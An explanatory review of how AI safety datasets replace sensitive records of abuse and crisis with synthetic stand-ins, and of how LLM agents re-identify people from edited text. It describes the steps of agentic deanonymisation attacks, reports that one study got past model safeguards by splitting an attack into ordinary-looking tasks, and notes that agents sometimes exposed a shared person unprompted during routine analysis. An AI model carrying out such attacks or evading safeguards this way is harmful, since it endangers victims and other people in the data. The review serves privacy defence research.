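# Replacing sensitive records with synthetic data in AI safety datasets and red-team corpora

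## Which records are replaced, why, and with what

Replacing sensitive records with synthetic data means building AI safety systems from substitutes for real records of harm. These systems include safety classifiers, which label text or images as harmful or harmless, or by type of harm, and safety tests, which measure how often a model misbehaves. The tests usually use a red-team corpus, a collection of prompts or conversations meant to draw out harmful behaviour. Both classifiers and tests need examples of harm or distress, and real examples tend to involve a person, such as the target of the abuse or the caller in crisis. A *sensitive record* is a real text, chat or image that documents harm or distress and could hurt someone in it if exposed. A *stand-in* is any record that a developer uses in its place, whether edited by a person, performed by actors, taken from another field or generated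 by a model.

### What safety datasets contain

Social media posts are the records most often replaced. Researchers collect them, have people mark each one as abusive or not, and train a classifier on the labelled posts. *Don't Augment, Rewrite?* (Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli, 2024) uses two typical collections: tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US elections, and a corpus of hate speech from several platforms.

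Conversations with chatbots show how people misuse a model or confide in one. A company can train its next filter on conversations that users or its current filter flagged as harmful. Outside researchers depend largely on volunteers. WildChat, a public collection, has 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, an average of fewer than two each. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected 138,231 conversations, about 460 per person, from 300 people who requested their own histories under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them for a few dollars.

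Victims' reports and the accompanying messages show abuse that isn't apparent from any single sentence. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ConVAWG*, a project on violence against women and girls, point out that stalking and coercive control unfold over many turns, while most research has looked at single toxic sentences or posts. For example, "Share your location" is a harmless request between friends but can be part of coercive control when it is the fifth demand of the morning.

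Researchers use counselling and crisis chats to train and test systems that estimate suicide risk or help counsellors. For example, *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's risk ratings with those of four experts on 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis line for people up to 25.

Red-team prompts are an exception, because most were never sensitive records. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets for language-model safety and found that 77.8% were for evaluation only. People, mostly the researchers who published them, wrote about half of the datasets by hand. A language model generated all of the text in 21 of the 102 datasets published from 2023 on. Very few of the 144 contained natural conversations between users and models, so researchers in this area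 started with artificial prompts and still lack real records.

### Why developers replace them

One obvious reason to replace a victim's account is that it can identify the victim, and the reader most likely to recognise it is the ex-partner who was there. Removing names may not be enough. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected multi-year chat histories but withholds even the scrubbed text, because a combination of life events can identify someone whose name has been removed. Users seem to share this worry. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82% of survey respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, and that respondents rated it as more sensitive than the contents of their emails.

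Laws and platform terms can block the sharing of records regardless of the risk to anyone. Under X's *Developer Policy*, people who share a dataset may, with narrow exceptions, pass on only the ID numbers of posts, which recipients then use to fetch the posts from X. Nobody can fetch a post that its author or X has removed, and anyone who stored a copy must delete it. Hateful posts are especially likely to disappear, and Casula and colleagues give the resulting decay of abuse datasets as one argument for synthetic replacements. X also requires written permission before anyone publishes findings about content that breaks its rules. Its *Restricted use cases* page forbids using X content to train any foundation or frontier model except Grok. Researchers who get access through the EU's Digital Services Act follow separate rules on sharing.

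Researchers sometimes can't get consent to read or share conversations. In *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot with 24 young Australians and afterwards asked permission to read the conversations. Only a handful agreed, and most never replied. One reason Thomas and colleagues give for not sharing the krisenchat transcripts is that they include minors who cannot consent.

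People disagree about what counts as consent. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, discusses the dispute over data sharing between Crisis Text Line, a free US text service for people in crisis, and Loris.ai, a company that Crisis Text Line's cofounder also ran. A critic of the service's academic data programme argued in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* that a person in an active crisis does not consent to research by accepting terms of service. Crisis Text Line replied, in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”*, that every texter receives a link to a plainly worded policy, must accept it, and can ask for deletion by texting one word. This reply describes the procedure, but the critic's objection was about the texter's state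 when accepting the terms.

A final reason to replace sensitive records is to spare the people who have to read them. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 content moderators at international contractors and studied a smaller US group with diagnostic interviews. In both samples, about 26% of moderators scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% scored above the cutoff for depression. Poor workplace culture was associated with worse depression, so reducing exposure would probably not solve the whole problem. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes an extra burden on red-teamers, who role-play with the model and help create the distressing content themselves.

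These reasons favour different remedies. Blanking out names gives the victim a little protection but does not spare the annotator from reading the abuse. People still have to read abuse even when it is wholly generated. Lyu and colleagues, for example, had a pool of six women rate their roughly 6,000 machine-written dialogues. A client who refused to share a conversation has presumably not agreed to let a model imitate it either.

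### From masking to pure invention

Stand-ins differ in how much of the real record they keep. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) distinguishes transformed data, which alter collected records, from augmented data, which extend them, and simulated data, which rest almost entirely on background knowledge. The less synthetic data draw on collected records, the more they depend on the maker's assumptions about the world being right. Safety data need a finer scale, which runs from closest to the real record to furthest from it: masking, surrogate details, full rewriting, generation from a private corpus, acting, borrowing from another field, and generation from a written policy alone.

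Take an invented report, of the kind a support chat might receive:

> Hi, it's Dana Whitlock, I'm a night-shift vet nurse in Harrow Bay. My ex Curtis turned up at my sister's on Sunday 9 March and knew I'd stopped for petrol on the way. On the Tuesday my mechanic found a tracker under the back bumper of my green Fiat. Curtis paid for half the car so he says it's his. Do I take it off or leave it there for the police?

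Masking deletes or blanks the names and other identifiers:

> Hi, it's PERSON, I'm a night-shift vet nurse in TOWN. My ex PERSON turned up at my sister's on DATE and knew I'd stopped for petrol on the way. On DATE my mechanic found a tracker under the back bumper of my green Fiat. PERSON paid for half the car so he says it's his. Do I take it off or leave it there for the police?

Masking has removed the names, the town and the dates, so the two-day gap between the visit and the discovery is lost too. The text still describes a night-shift vet nurse with a green Fiat. The shift, the job and the car are quasi-identifiers, details that identify nobody alone but can do so in combination. Masking can also remove more useful information than it seems to. In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026), masking handles, links, numbers and emojis in Reddit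 posts lowered both the privacy risk and the usefulness of the text.

A surrogate is a false but plausible detail in place of a true one:

> Hi, it's Priya Nolan, I'm a night-shift care worker in Aldermere. My ex Tom turned up at my sister's on Sunday 6 April and knew I'd stopped for petrol on the way. On the Tuesday my mechanic found a tracker under the back bumper of my grey Polo. Tom paid for half the car so he says it's his. Do I take it off or leave it there for the police?

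This version also removes the true job, car and calendar date, yet it still reads like something a person typed and keeps the gap from Sunday to Tuesday. *SHIELD* (2026), a collection of real clinical notes, preserves intervals in the same way, by shifting all of one patient's dates by a single offset of between 3 and 90 days. Consistency is harder with names. In *The Text Beside the Image* (2026), software gives each name a fixed replacement across the whole corpus, but it treats "Weber" and "Kay Weber" as different names, so one person can appear as two people. Whatever surrogates are used, the story and nearly all the wording are still Dana's, and Curtis would recognize them.

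Full rewriting changes the wording too:

> my ex always knows where ive been and now it turns out theres a gps thing on my car. he reckons its fine cos he helped pay for it. should i pull it off or do the cops need to see it

The rewrite leaves out the sister, the petrol stop and the mechanic, and so loses the chain of events by which she worked it out. It keeps the quarrel over who owns the car and her question about evidence. Casula and colleagues automated this step. They asked a language model for at least nine rewordings of each post, discarded those too close to the original and those that a classifier no longer gave the original label, and picked one of the rest at random.

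Generating records from a private corpus removes the one-to-one link between originals and replacements. A model learns from the whole collection and writes new reports, and Dana's report might only slightly increase how often they mention trackers. Some methods add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the aim as preserving the source's overall trends while protecting each contributor. Without such a limit, calling data "synthetic" gives little assurance of privacy. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, found that machine-learning papers frequently use synthetic data in privacy-sensitive settings without saying what attack they protect against. The UK's Office for National Statistics would reserve the word "synthetic" for data built only from a dataset's format and value ranges, because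 a model that preserves fine detail is likely to reproduce some real records in full.

People can also act out replacement records. For *GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026), two experienced counsellors wrote 50 German e-mail counselling cases, and 34 counsellors produced 36 more by corresponding with 13 students who played clients. The team compared the mix of counsellor moves in these cases with the mix in 124 real conversations, which clients had donated and which remain private. They used a divergence that runs from 0, for identical mixes, to 1, for mixes with no moves in common. The acted cases diverged from the real ones by 0.020, while two borrowed corpora, one of English emotional-support chats and one of motivational interviewing demonstrations, diverged by 0.27 and 0.31. Language explains part of that gap, though Steigerwald and colleagues argue that translation would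 not remove the differences in format and register. The acted cases were weakest on the client side, because the students tended to overplay the emotion.

At the bottom of the ladder a model gets only a description of the harm, say "covert location monitoring by a current or former partner":

> I think my ex-boyfriend put a GPS tracker on my car without my consent. I feel scared and unsafe. What should I do?

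The synthetic record contains no real person. It also leaves out the half-owned car, which made the case hard, and the question about evidence. It replaces them with the maker's guesses, for instance that people who report stalking name their feelings and talk about consent, though Dana did neither. Few projects remove quite this much real material. Lyu and colleagues worked from prosecutors' definitions, national crime statistics and 410 public reviews of domestic homicides. The reviews tie the dialogues to real events but probably skew them towards cases that ended in a death.

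### Fidelity for a given use

Fidelity is how closely a replacement behaves like the real record for a given use. The UK Statistics Authority's *Synthetic Data and Ethics* guidance describes it as a sliding scale and recommends that the intended use determine how the data are made. In safety work, the most important distinction is often whether the data are for training or testing. A training set can have somewhat inaccurate proportions as long as it teaches the boundary between harmful and harmless, but a test set has to produce an accurate score.

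Suppose nine in ten real stalking reports are plain ("he put a tracker on my car") and a classifier misses 2% of those, while one in ten is oblique ("he always knows where I've been") and it misses 40%. Its miss rate on real reports is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. If only one in a hundred generated reports is oblique, the measured miss rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 2.4%, less than half the true rate. The same generated reports might still be adequate for training, since the classifier can learn something from a few hundred oblique examples even when their share is wrong. The legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey, quoted by Cofone and colleagues, similarly suggest that where explainability is essential, the law might allow synthetic data for training but not for testing.

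The smallest dataset in the review by Röttger and colleagues has 40 hand-written prompts that test whether a model will produce hate speech. That is enough to expose a failure but far too few to train a model. Generated conversations also have one advantage over real ones for testing. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), researchers could score exactly how much a model inferred about a speaker because they had written the speaker's profile.

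Even within a single use, whether synthetic records can replace real ones depends on what a developer wants to learn. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten real, partly real and synthetic counselling datasets. The synthetic sessions often ended plausibly, with the patient's distress falling, but the patient's next turn depended too little on what the counsellor had just said. Such sessions might be adequate for a system that judges how a conversation ended, but they are poor training data for one that has to learn which replies help.

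Experiments can therefore measure how much a synthetic replacement loses at a given level of protection, for which use and for whose cases, but they can't settle whether synthetic data are good enough in general. Average results hide the differences between people's cases. The rare kinds of case in a dataset often include the most serious abuse. Rare records are also the easiest to trace to a person, and Cofone and colleagues note that privacy techniques tend to reduce accuracy most for groups with few records. For example, someone whose stalker co-owns her car has more to fear from publication than most people, and her kind of case is more likely to be missing from the data that replace her report.

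## How people are identified from edited records

Re-identification means working out whom a record describes after someone has removed the names. It requires details that remain in the record and another source that links those details to a name. That source can be a website, a leaked database or an ex-partner's memory.

### Early attacks on tables

Early work on re-identification dealt mostly with tables. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of people in the United States. In 2006 AOL released users' search histories without their names, and some people were identified from their searches. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov took film ratings that Netflix had released without names and matched some of them to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method gave more weight to obscure films, because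 two accounts that rated the same obscure documentary in the same week are more likely to belong to one person than two that rated the same blockbuster.

These attacks took expertise, custom software and a lot of manual checking. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated them with general-purpose AI agents that had only plain-language instructions. In the Netflix test, an agent received two of a person's ratings, with some of the stars and dates slightly wrong, and had to find that person among 1,000 users. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method. The AOL test had no list of candidates, so the agent had to search the web. Ko and colleagues chose 40 search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and the agent named 10 people whose identities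 the researchers could confirm from public sources.

Tables have a well-understood defence called *k*-anonymity. The publisher coarsens or deletes entries, for instance by replacing a birth date with a birth year, until every row matches at least *k* − 1 others in the columns an outsider might know. This can still fail, for example when all the matching rows share a diagnosis and the outsider learns it anyway, but the publisher can at least see which columns are risky.

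Free text has no columns, and nobody can list in advance which details an outsider might recognise. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a commenter who walked over to see the "left shark" after final exams. The comment contains no place name for software to mask, but the left shark was a performer in the half-time show of the 2015 Super Bowl, so the commenter probably lived in Glendale, Arizona, at the time.

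The usual way of scoring such software hides this weakness. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* explains that human annotators mark the identifiers in a set of documents, and the software's score depends on how many of them it removes. Missing a clue that the annotators did not mark therefore doesn't lower the score. Staab and colleagues also point out that if a comment contains two clues to the writer's age and the software removes one, it scores 50%, even though the age is as easy to work out as before.

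Conversations with chatbots tend to reveal more than search histories. Someone who types "knee pain" into a search engine reveals very little. Ko and colleagues note that an assistant will ask how the injury happened, and the user may then say when, where and during which sport. Support chats and crisis lines draw out details in the same way, since a counsellor has to ask questions to help.

### How a language model finds a name

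*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into four steps: extracting clues, searching for candidates, comparing them and stating a confidence level.

Suppose the record is an interview with an engineer whose name and employer are missing. The model first lists every detail that narrows down who is speaking, including those the engineer only implied. A remark about the morning ferry suggests an island or a harbour town, and a complaint about a new building code suggests a year.

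The model then searches the web for combinations of these clues, reads the results and adjusts its next search. If the attacker already has a set of candidates, such as all the accounts on a forum, software instead turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for profiles with similar content. It then picks the few dozen candidates whose embeddings are closest to the record's.

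Next, the model compares each candidate with the whole record. For example, an engineer in the right town who qualified two years after the project ended cannot be the speaker. Older methods mostly skipped this step and chose the candidate with the highest similarity score.

Finally, the model outputs a confidence rating for each answer, and the attacker keeps only the answers above a threshold. Raising the threshold tends to increase precision, the share of the attack's named identities that are right, but lower recall, the share of findable people it names correctly. A blackmailer with thousands of records can accept low recall because a few reliable names are enough.

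An AI company would have trouble stopping people from using its models to identify someone from an edited record, because summarising a text, searching the web and ranking results are all ordinary requests. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) got past models' safeguards by splitting the attack into tasks like these.

### Tests on real people

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details. Li took the 125 interviews with scientists and picked out the 24 that mentioned a publication. Using a model with web search, Li traced six of the 24 to a specific publication, and so to its authors. Some of these publications were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

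Several of these scientists revealed little at first but said more in answer to the interviewer's follow-up questions. When Li told Anthropic, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But some interviewees had criticised colleagues, who had not agreed to the release. This problem is greater in abuse records, because a victim's account is usually also about a partner, children and friends.

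Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify people from the same interviews. They chose 33 scientists who had talked about past research, and their agent named nine of them correctly and two wrongly. Neither this count nor Li's is certain, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants. The researchers had to judge each identification by how well a publication or profile fitted the transcript.

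For a firmer test, Lermen and colleagues collected accounts whose owners had revealed their identities. Most came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A model removed names, links and usernames, and an agent then tried to identify the owners.

| Whom the agent tried to name | People | Named correctly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users who had linked their LinkedIn profile | 338 | 226 (67%) | 90% |
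| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 (52%) | 72% |
| Reddit users asking for feedback on their CV | 36 | 9 (25%) | 90% |
| Scientists in Anthropic's interviews | 33 | 9 (27%) | 82% |

The Hacker News figure is probably too high for the average account, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. People who link to their own CV are not trying to hide, and they may write more freely about their work than people who are. The CV group was harder to identify because many in it discussed software in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project.

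The attack can also start with a known person and look for that person's hidden account. Lermen and colleagues give the example of a stalker. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, the attack found 45.1% of them, while a version of the old Netflix method found 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from comparing candidates, since recall was 4.4% without that step.

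People are much easier to identify when they have written more. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts into two profiles and tried to match them using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A donated chat history with hundreds of conversations is therefore much riskier to publish than the one or two conversations that a typical WildChat user contributed.

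In all of these matching tests the right answer was somewhere among the candidates. In a published corpus many people may have no public profile to match, and every name that the attack gives for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues work out the effect. Let π be the share of people who have a match, *r* the recall, *w* the share of matchable people who get a wrong name, and *f* the share of unmatchable people who get any name at all. Then

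precision = π*r* / (π*r* + π*w* + (1 − π)*f*)

An attack's precision falls as fewer people have a match. Suppose an attack has a recall of 40% and gives a wrong name to 2% of people, whether or not they have a match. Its precision is 95% (0.40 / 0.42) if everyone has a match, 67% if one person in ten does, and 17% if one in a hundred does. The attacker can respond by naming people only when more confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that an attack on Reddit profiles could find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is shaky, because it implies a false name for no more than about one person in a million, and the test included only 5,000 people without a match.

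A corpus can still be unsafe when identification has low precision, because an angry ex-partner who attributes an account of abuse to the wrong woman puts her in danger too.

The test closest to real safety data is small. Ko and colleagues started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own research group, kept 30 that touched on private matters, and masked names, email addresses and file paths. An agent that read the 30 conversations together correctly named one person by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of events. It could only narrow the candidates to a broad group for the other conversations. The agent was not told that the logs came from at most 12 people, so it had to search the whole web.

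### Tests with known identities

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, extended the attack to all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews. Their first pass produced 124 confident answers, but in 60 the model had found the dataset online. They ran the promising cases up to four times and counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repetition filters out lucky guesses, but it cannot catch mistakes the model makes every time or show how many identifiable people the attack missed.

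Wen and Li therefore built a test set with known answers. They started with 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names and had linked to web pages about themselves. One model extracted facts from those pages. Another used the facts to write an interview in the style of Anthropic's, hinting at employers and published works without naming them. Two more models checked the results, and human reviewers examined everything the models flagged. When 30 people tried to tell these transcripts from real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. Although the transcripts are machine-written, each describes one real person closely enough that Wen and Li have decided not to release them.

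The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and settings and blocked all search results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. The best five combinations identified the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of transcripts. Two of those five used models whose weights anyone can download, so no company could switch the attack off. Three models also identified 15% to 28% of the people without any web search, using what they had learned in training, and taking a page offline will not protect people who can be identified this way.

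The hardest part was finding the right page. Even the best model got the person's name to appear in its search results in only 53.3% of transcripts. Once the name appeared, the models gave the right answer 91.2% of the time. Their confidence was also a good indicator of whether an answer was right. For six of the strongest setups, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

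On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Universities publish each professor's research topics and papers, whereas dozens of actors share the credits of one film. Fame apparently matters less than whether the public record describes a person in the terms the person uses in conversation.

### Masking and false details

To test defences, Wen and Li used 143 transcripts, drawn evenly from the easy and hard cases, in which at least one of twelve attackers had already identified the interviewee. The attackers named the right person 75.1% of the time on average. This rate applies to identifiable people, not to interviewees in general.

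Masking lowered the attackers' average success rate to 62.0%. Wen and Li masked the transcripts with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that finds names, places and similar items, and that many publishers of chat datasets rely on. It changed only 0.42% of the characters. At least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the transcripts, because attackers usually identified people from an ordinary description of a role, together with a project and a period of time. Having a model paraphrase the masked text lowered the average further, to 45.9%.

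Masking software also misses some names, a problem that medical researchers have studied for longer. In a clinical note where every other name has been replaced with PERSON, a leftover "Whitlock" is obviously real. In *Hiding in plain sight*, Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) suggested replacing the names that the software finds with realistic surrogates, so that a reader cannot tell which name is the leftover. They estimated that this could in effect protect more than 99% of identifiers when the software catches 94% to 98% of them.

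An attacker can partly undo this protection by imitating the hospital's process, which researchers call a parrot attack. In a test on 800 outpatient notes from Washington State, a researcher playing the attacker labelled everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes, trained software on those labels and ran it on the other half. Programs trained on similar notes tend to miss similar things, so any name the attacker's program skipped was likely to be a real one that the hospital's program had also missed. The attacker picked out 211 of the 310 real identifiers that had leaked, along with 191 surrogates. Only about half of the guesses were right, and the attacker couldn't tell which ones.

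Using the same surrogate for a person throughout makes the text more realistic but creates another weakness, according to *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*. If a patient appears as "Nolan" nine times and as "Whitlock" once, an attacker can guess that Whitlock is the real name, so one missed replacement exposes all ten mentions. Changing the surrogate at every mention would break the link, but a reader or classifier could no longer follow who did what to whom, which is most of the content in a record of stalking.

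Surrogate names do little against an attacker who identifies the speaker from the details of the story. Wen and Li therefore also replaced facts about the speaker, such as a job or a place, with plausible false ones of the same kind. This was their most effective text edit. It changed 0.85% of the characters and cut the attackers' average accuracy to 34.2%, but at least one attacker still succeeded on 99 of the 143 transcripts.

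One reason is that people often refer to the same fact more than once. If the editor changes the city in the first answer but misses a mention of its harbour in the fifth, an attacker can still search for the true city. The other reason is that several of the attackers noticed the contradictions but took them for transcription errors. Interviews do contain mishearings and slips, so an attacker who finds someone matching nearly every detail has good reason to ignore the one that doesn't fit.

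False details can hide a speaker's identity, but the editor has to change enough of them, and change them everywhere they appear. Suppose a transcript contains six independent clues, each true of one person in 50, and an attacker finds somebody who fits five of them. In a city of a million people, the expected number who fit all five by coincidence is roughly 1,000,000 × (1/50)⁵, or 0.003. The sixth clue is therefore much more likely to be a transcription error than a sign that the speaker is someone else who fits the other five. If the editor falsifies three clues, the three true ones fit roughly 1,000,000 × (1/50)³ people, or eight, and the attacker can't tell which of them is speaking. Every change also puts something false into the record, which matters if a classifier is supposed to learn from it.

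Wen and Li also looked at which clues the attackers had searched for, and trained a small model to find passages containing such clues. Deleting the passages it marked, 2.64% of the text, reduced average accuracy to 35.1%. This works about as well as using false details and adds no untrue statements, though it leaves gaps.

### Editing with an attacker in the loop

Staab and colleagues had earlier used a simulated attacker to guide the editing, a method they call adversarial anonymisation. One model reads a text, guesses the writer's age, sex, location, occupation and similar attributes, and gives its reasons. A second model then edits only the passages that led to those guesses. For example, it might change "my husband" to "my partner". The models repeat this process on the edited text until the first model can no longer guess the attributes or they reach a set number of rounds.

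They tried this on the comments of 426 Reddit users. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments, 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked them, and 41.6% after five rounds of adversarial anonymisation. An editing model given the same number of rounds but not shown the guesses did about ten percentage points worse. Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. For example, a post about shades of lipstick suggests that the writer is a woman, even if it doesn't mention the writer's sex. The edits were better at removing precise details than vague ones such as the writer's country, which can't identify anyone on its own. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city 1.3% of the time and the right country 46.1% of the time.

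Guessing someone's age falls well short of finding their name. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tests edited texts against attackers that search the web, and introduces a method called AURA. First, a model searches the web and lists what could identify the particular speaker, in addition to the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues used. AURA then uses the cycle of guessing and editing only to identify which passages need to change. It blanks out those passages and writes four alternative sets of replacements. Among the sets that aren't too specific, it picks the one that leaks the least information, and breaks ties by choosing the one that loses the least content.

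The test used 53 of Anthropic's interviews, each of which an earlier attack had traced to a person or to a small group, such as the co-authors of a paper. Three models then attacked the edited versions. To measure how much useful content survived, Li and colleagues paired facts about each speaker's background with facts about what the speaker had said, and counted how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover. One pair might be that the speaker is a pharmacist and that she double-checks the doses an AI suggests.

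| Method | Identified, out of 53 (range over three attackers) | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Method of Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Word-by-word differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
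| Word-by-word differential privacy, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The last two rows show a method that replaces words at random, within the mathematical limit of differential privacy. The number ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε is stricter. At ε = 10, nobody could identify the speakers, but no useful content remained. At ε = 140, the method preserved content less well than AURA and protected privacy no better.

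Most of AURA's privacy gain seems to come from the list tailored to each speaker. When AURA used only the eight standard attributes, attackers identified between 3 and 14 people. Given the same eight attributes and underlying model as the older method, it protected people about as well and kept 6.4 percentage points more content, though the uncertainty range is 0.1 to 12.7. A single careful rewrite by a model was a poor substitute. Detailed instructions for that rewrite left more people identifiable than brief ones did, probably because they also specified what to preserve.

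In the version with eight attributes, readers could recover 95.1% of the facts about what people had said but only 75.3% of the facts about who they were. That is a good trade-off for a study of how professionals use AI, but it may be a worse one for abuse data, because a classifier needs to know the relationship between the two people, and AURA treats relationship status as something to hide.

AURA also gives no mathematical guarantee. Its results hold for three attackers, and Li and colleagues recommend testing a dataset against several before release and telling participants that some risk remains. Attackers improve quickly. On Wen and Li's 143 unedited transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42.0% of the speakers using web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest setting. Nobody can withdraw a dataset once others have copied it,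 so the editing has to withstand future models and future web pages.

### Victims, and attackers who know them

Nearly everyone in these tests had a public footprint. They were scientists with publications, programmers with LinkedIn profiles, or people who had invited questions from Reddit users. Wen and Li say their rates should not be read as estimates for the general population. A night-shift care worker with no web page about her job would probably be harder for a stranger to find than a professor. But a local news report or court record could describe what happened to her in much the same words she used in a support chat. None of these experiments used accounts of abuse, so the rate for victims could be lower or higher than for professionals.

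The experiments also assume that the attacker is a stranger who has to find a name. Someone who already suspects a particular person has an easier task. Ko and colleagues tested a simple version of this with pairs of small tables that had one person in common. When the request named the person to look for, o4-mini's success rate rose from 48% to 72% and Claude 4.5's from 92% to 98%, while GPT-5's stayed at 85%. Even when asked only for a routine business analysis of the two tables, the agents pointed out the shared person in 13% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, so an analyst could expose someone without meaning to.

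An abusive ex-partner knows far more than those tables contained, and much of it is not online. In the invented stalking report, Curtis knows about the sister, the petrol stop and who paid for the car. He doesn't need to search for public information about Dana. He only has to decide whether one account is hers. If he recognises it, he may already know most of what it describes, but he learns that she has found the tracker and is thinking of going to the police.

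Staab and colleagues warn that their edits may fail against an attacker with background knowledge, and AURA has the same limitation. It looks for identifying details by searching the web, and its searches give no reason to remove a petrol stop that only two people know about. An editor could ask the victim which details her ex-partner would recognise, if she can still be reached and is willing to go through the account again. Otherwise the editor has to assume he would recognise any of them, and cutting every event he witnessed would leave very little of a stalking report.

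## Generating new records from a private corpus

When a model trained on a collection of reports writes new ones, none of them is Dana's. But because the model also learned from hers, traces of her report can appear in the published text.

### How generated text leaks

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words and choosing one. Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular collection, raises the probability of the phrases in that collection. If even one report in the collection contains an odd phrase, the model becomes slightly more likely to write it, and an attacker with tens of thousands of generated reports may be able to detect the increase.

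A membership inference attack tells whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker needs a copy of the record, but can still learn something sensitive from its membership. If the corpus consists of messages to a stalking helpline, for example, membership shows that the writer contacted the helpline. Resistance to membership inference also implies resistance to worse attacks, such as reconstructing records from the output, because anyone who can reconstruct a record also knows that it was in the corpus.

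Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, carried out the attack using only the generated text. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on 43,296 sentences from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. Before fine-tuning, they prepared 1,000 test records, known as canaries, and planted about half of them in the corpus, 12 times each. The model then generated as many new records as the corpus had contained, and the attacker had to work out which canaries had been planted.

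The attacker starts by counting how often each word follows each other word in the generated text. These counts give the probability of a word *w* after a word *v*:

P(*w* after *v*) = (count of "*v w*" + 1) / (count of *v* + number of different words)

The attacker multiplies these probabilities along a canary to get its score. Adding 1 to each count keeps a pair that never occurs from making the score zero. Ordinary phrases score well whether or not anyone planted them, so the attacker also trains four reference models, two with the canary and two without, and divides the canary's score by its average score on their output. A high ratio suggests that the canary was in the corpus.

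Attack success is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted record scores higher than a randomly chosen one that was left out. Guessing gives 0.5. For canaries that resembled the rest of the corpus, the attack reached 0.74 on reviews and 0.68 on news. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the left-out canaries, it identified 10.4% of the planted reviews and 5.0% of the planted news articles. An attacker who could query the model itself reached AUCs of 0.91 on reviews and 0.99 on news. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model, so keeping the model private greatly reduces exposure.

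The generated text contained almost no copying. Even the canary that the attack identified most confidently shared no run of more than 52 of its 296 characters with any generated record. The attack detected it because the generated text contained the phrase "Embed from Getty Images" twice in a row, which none of the reference models had produced. A developer who searches the output for copied sentences would therefore miss most of this leakage. The text was also good enough to train classifiers, which were 91.5% accurate on real reviews and 90.0% on real news, compared with 92.3% and 94.4% for classifiers trained on the real records.

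Unusual canaries were easier to detect through the model but harder through the text it generated. The model memorised strange strings of words very well, but it wrote in response to prompts such as "This is a sentence with a positive sentiment", and nothing in an ordinary review leads into a strange string. As the canaries approached random words, the attack on the text became no better than guessing.

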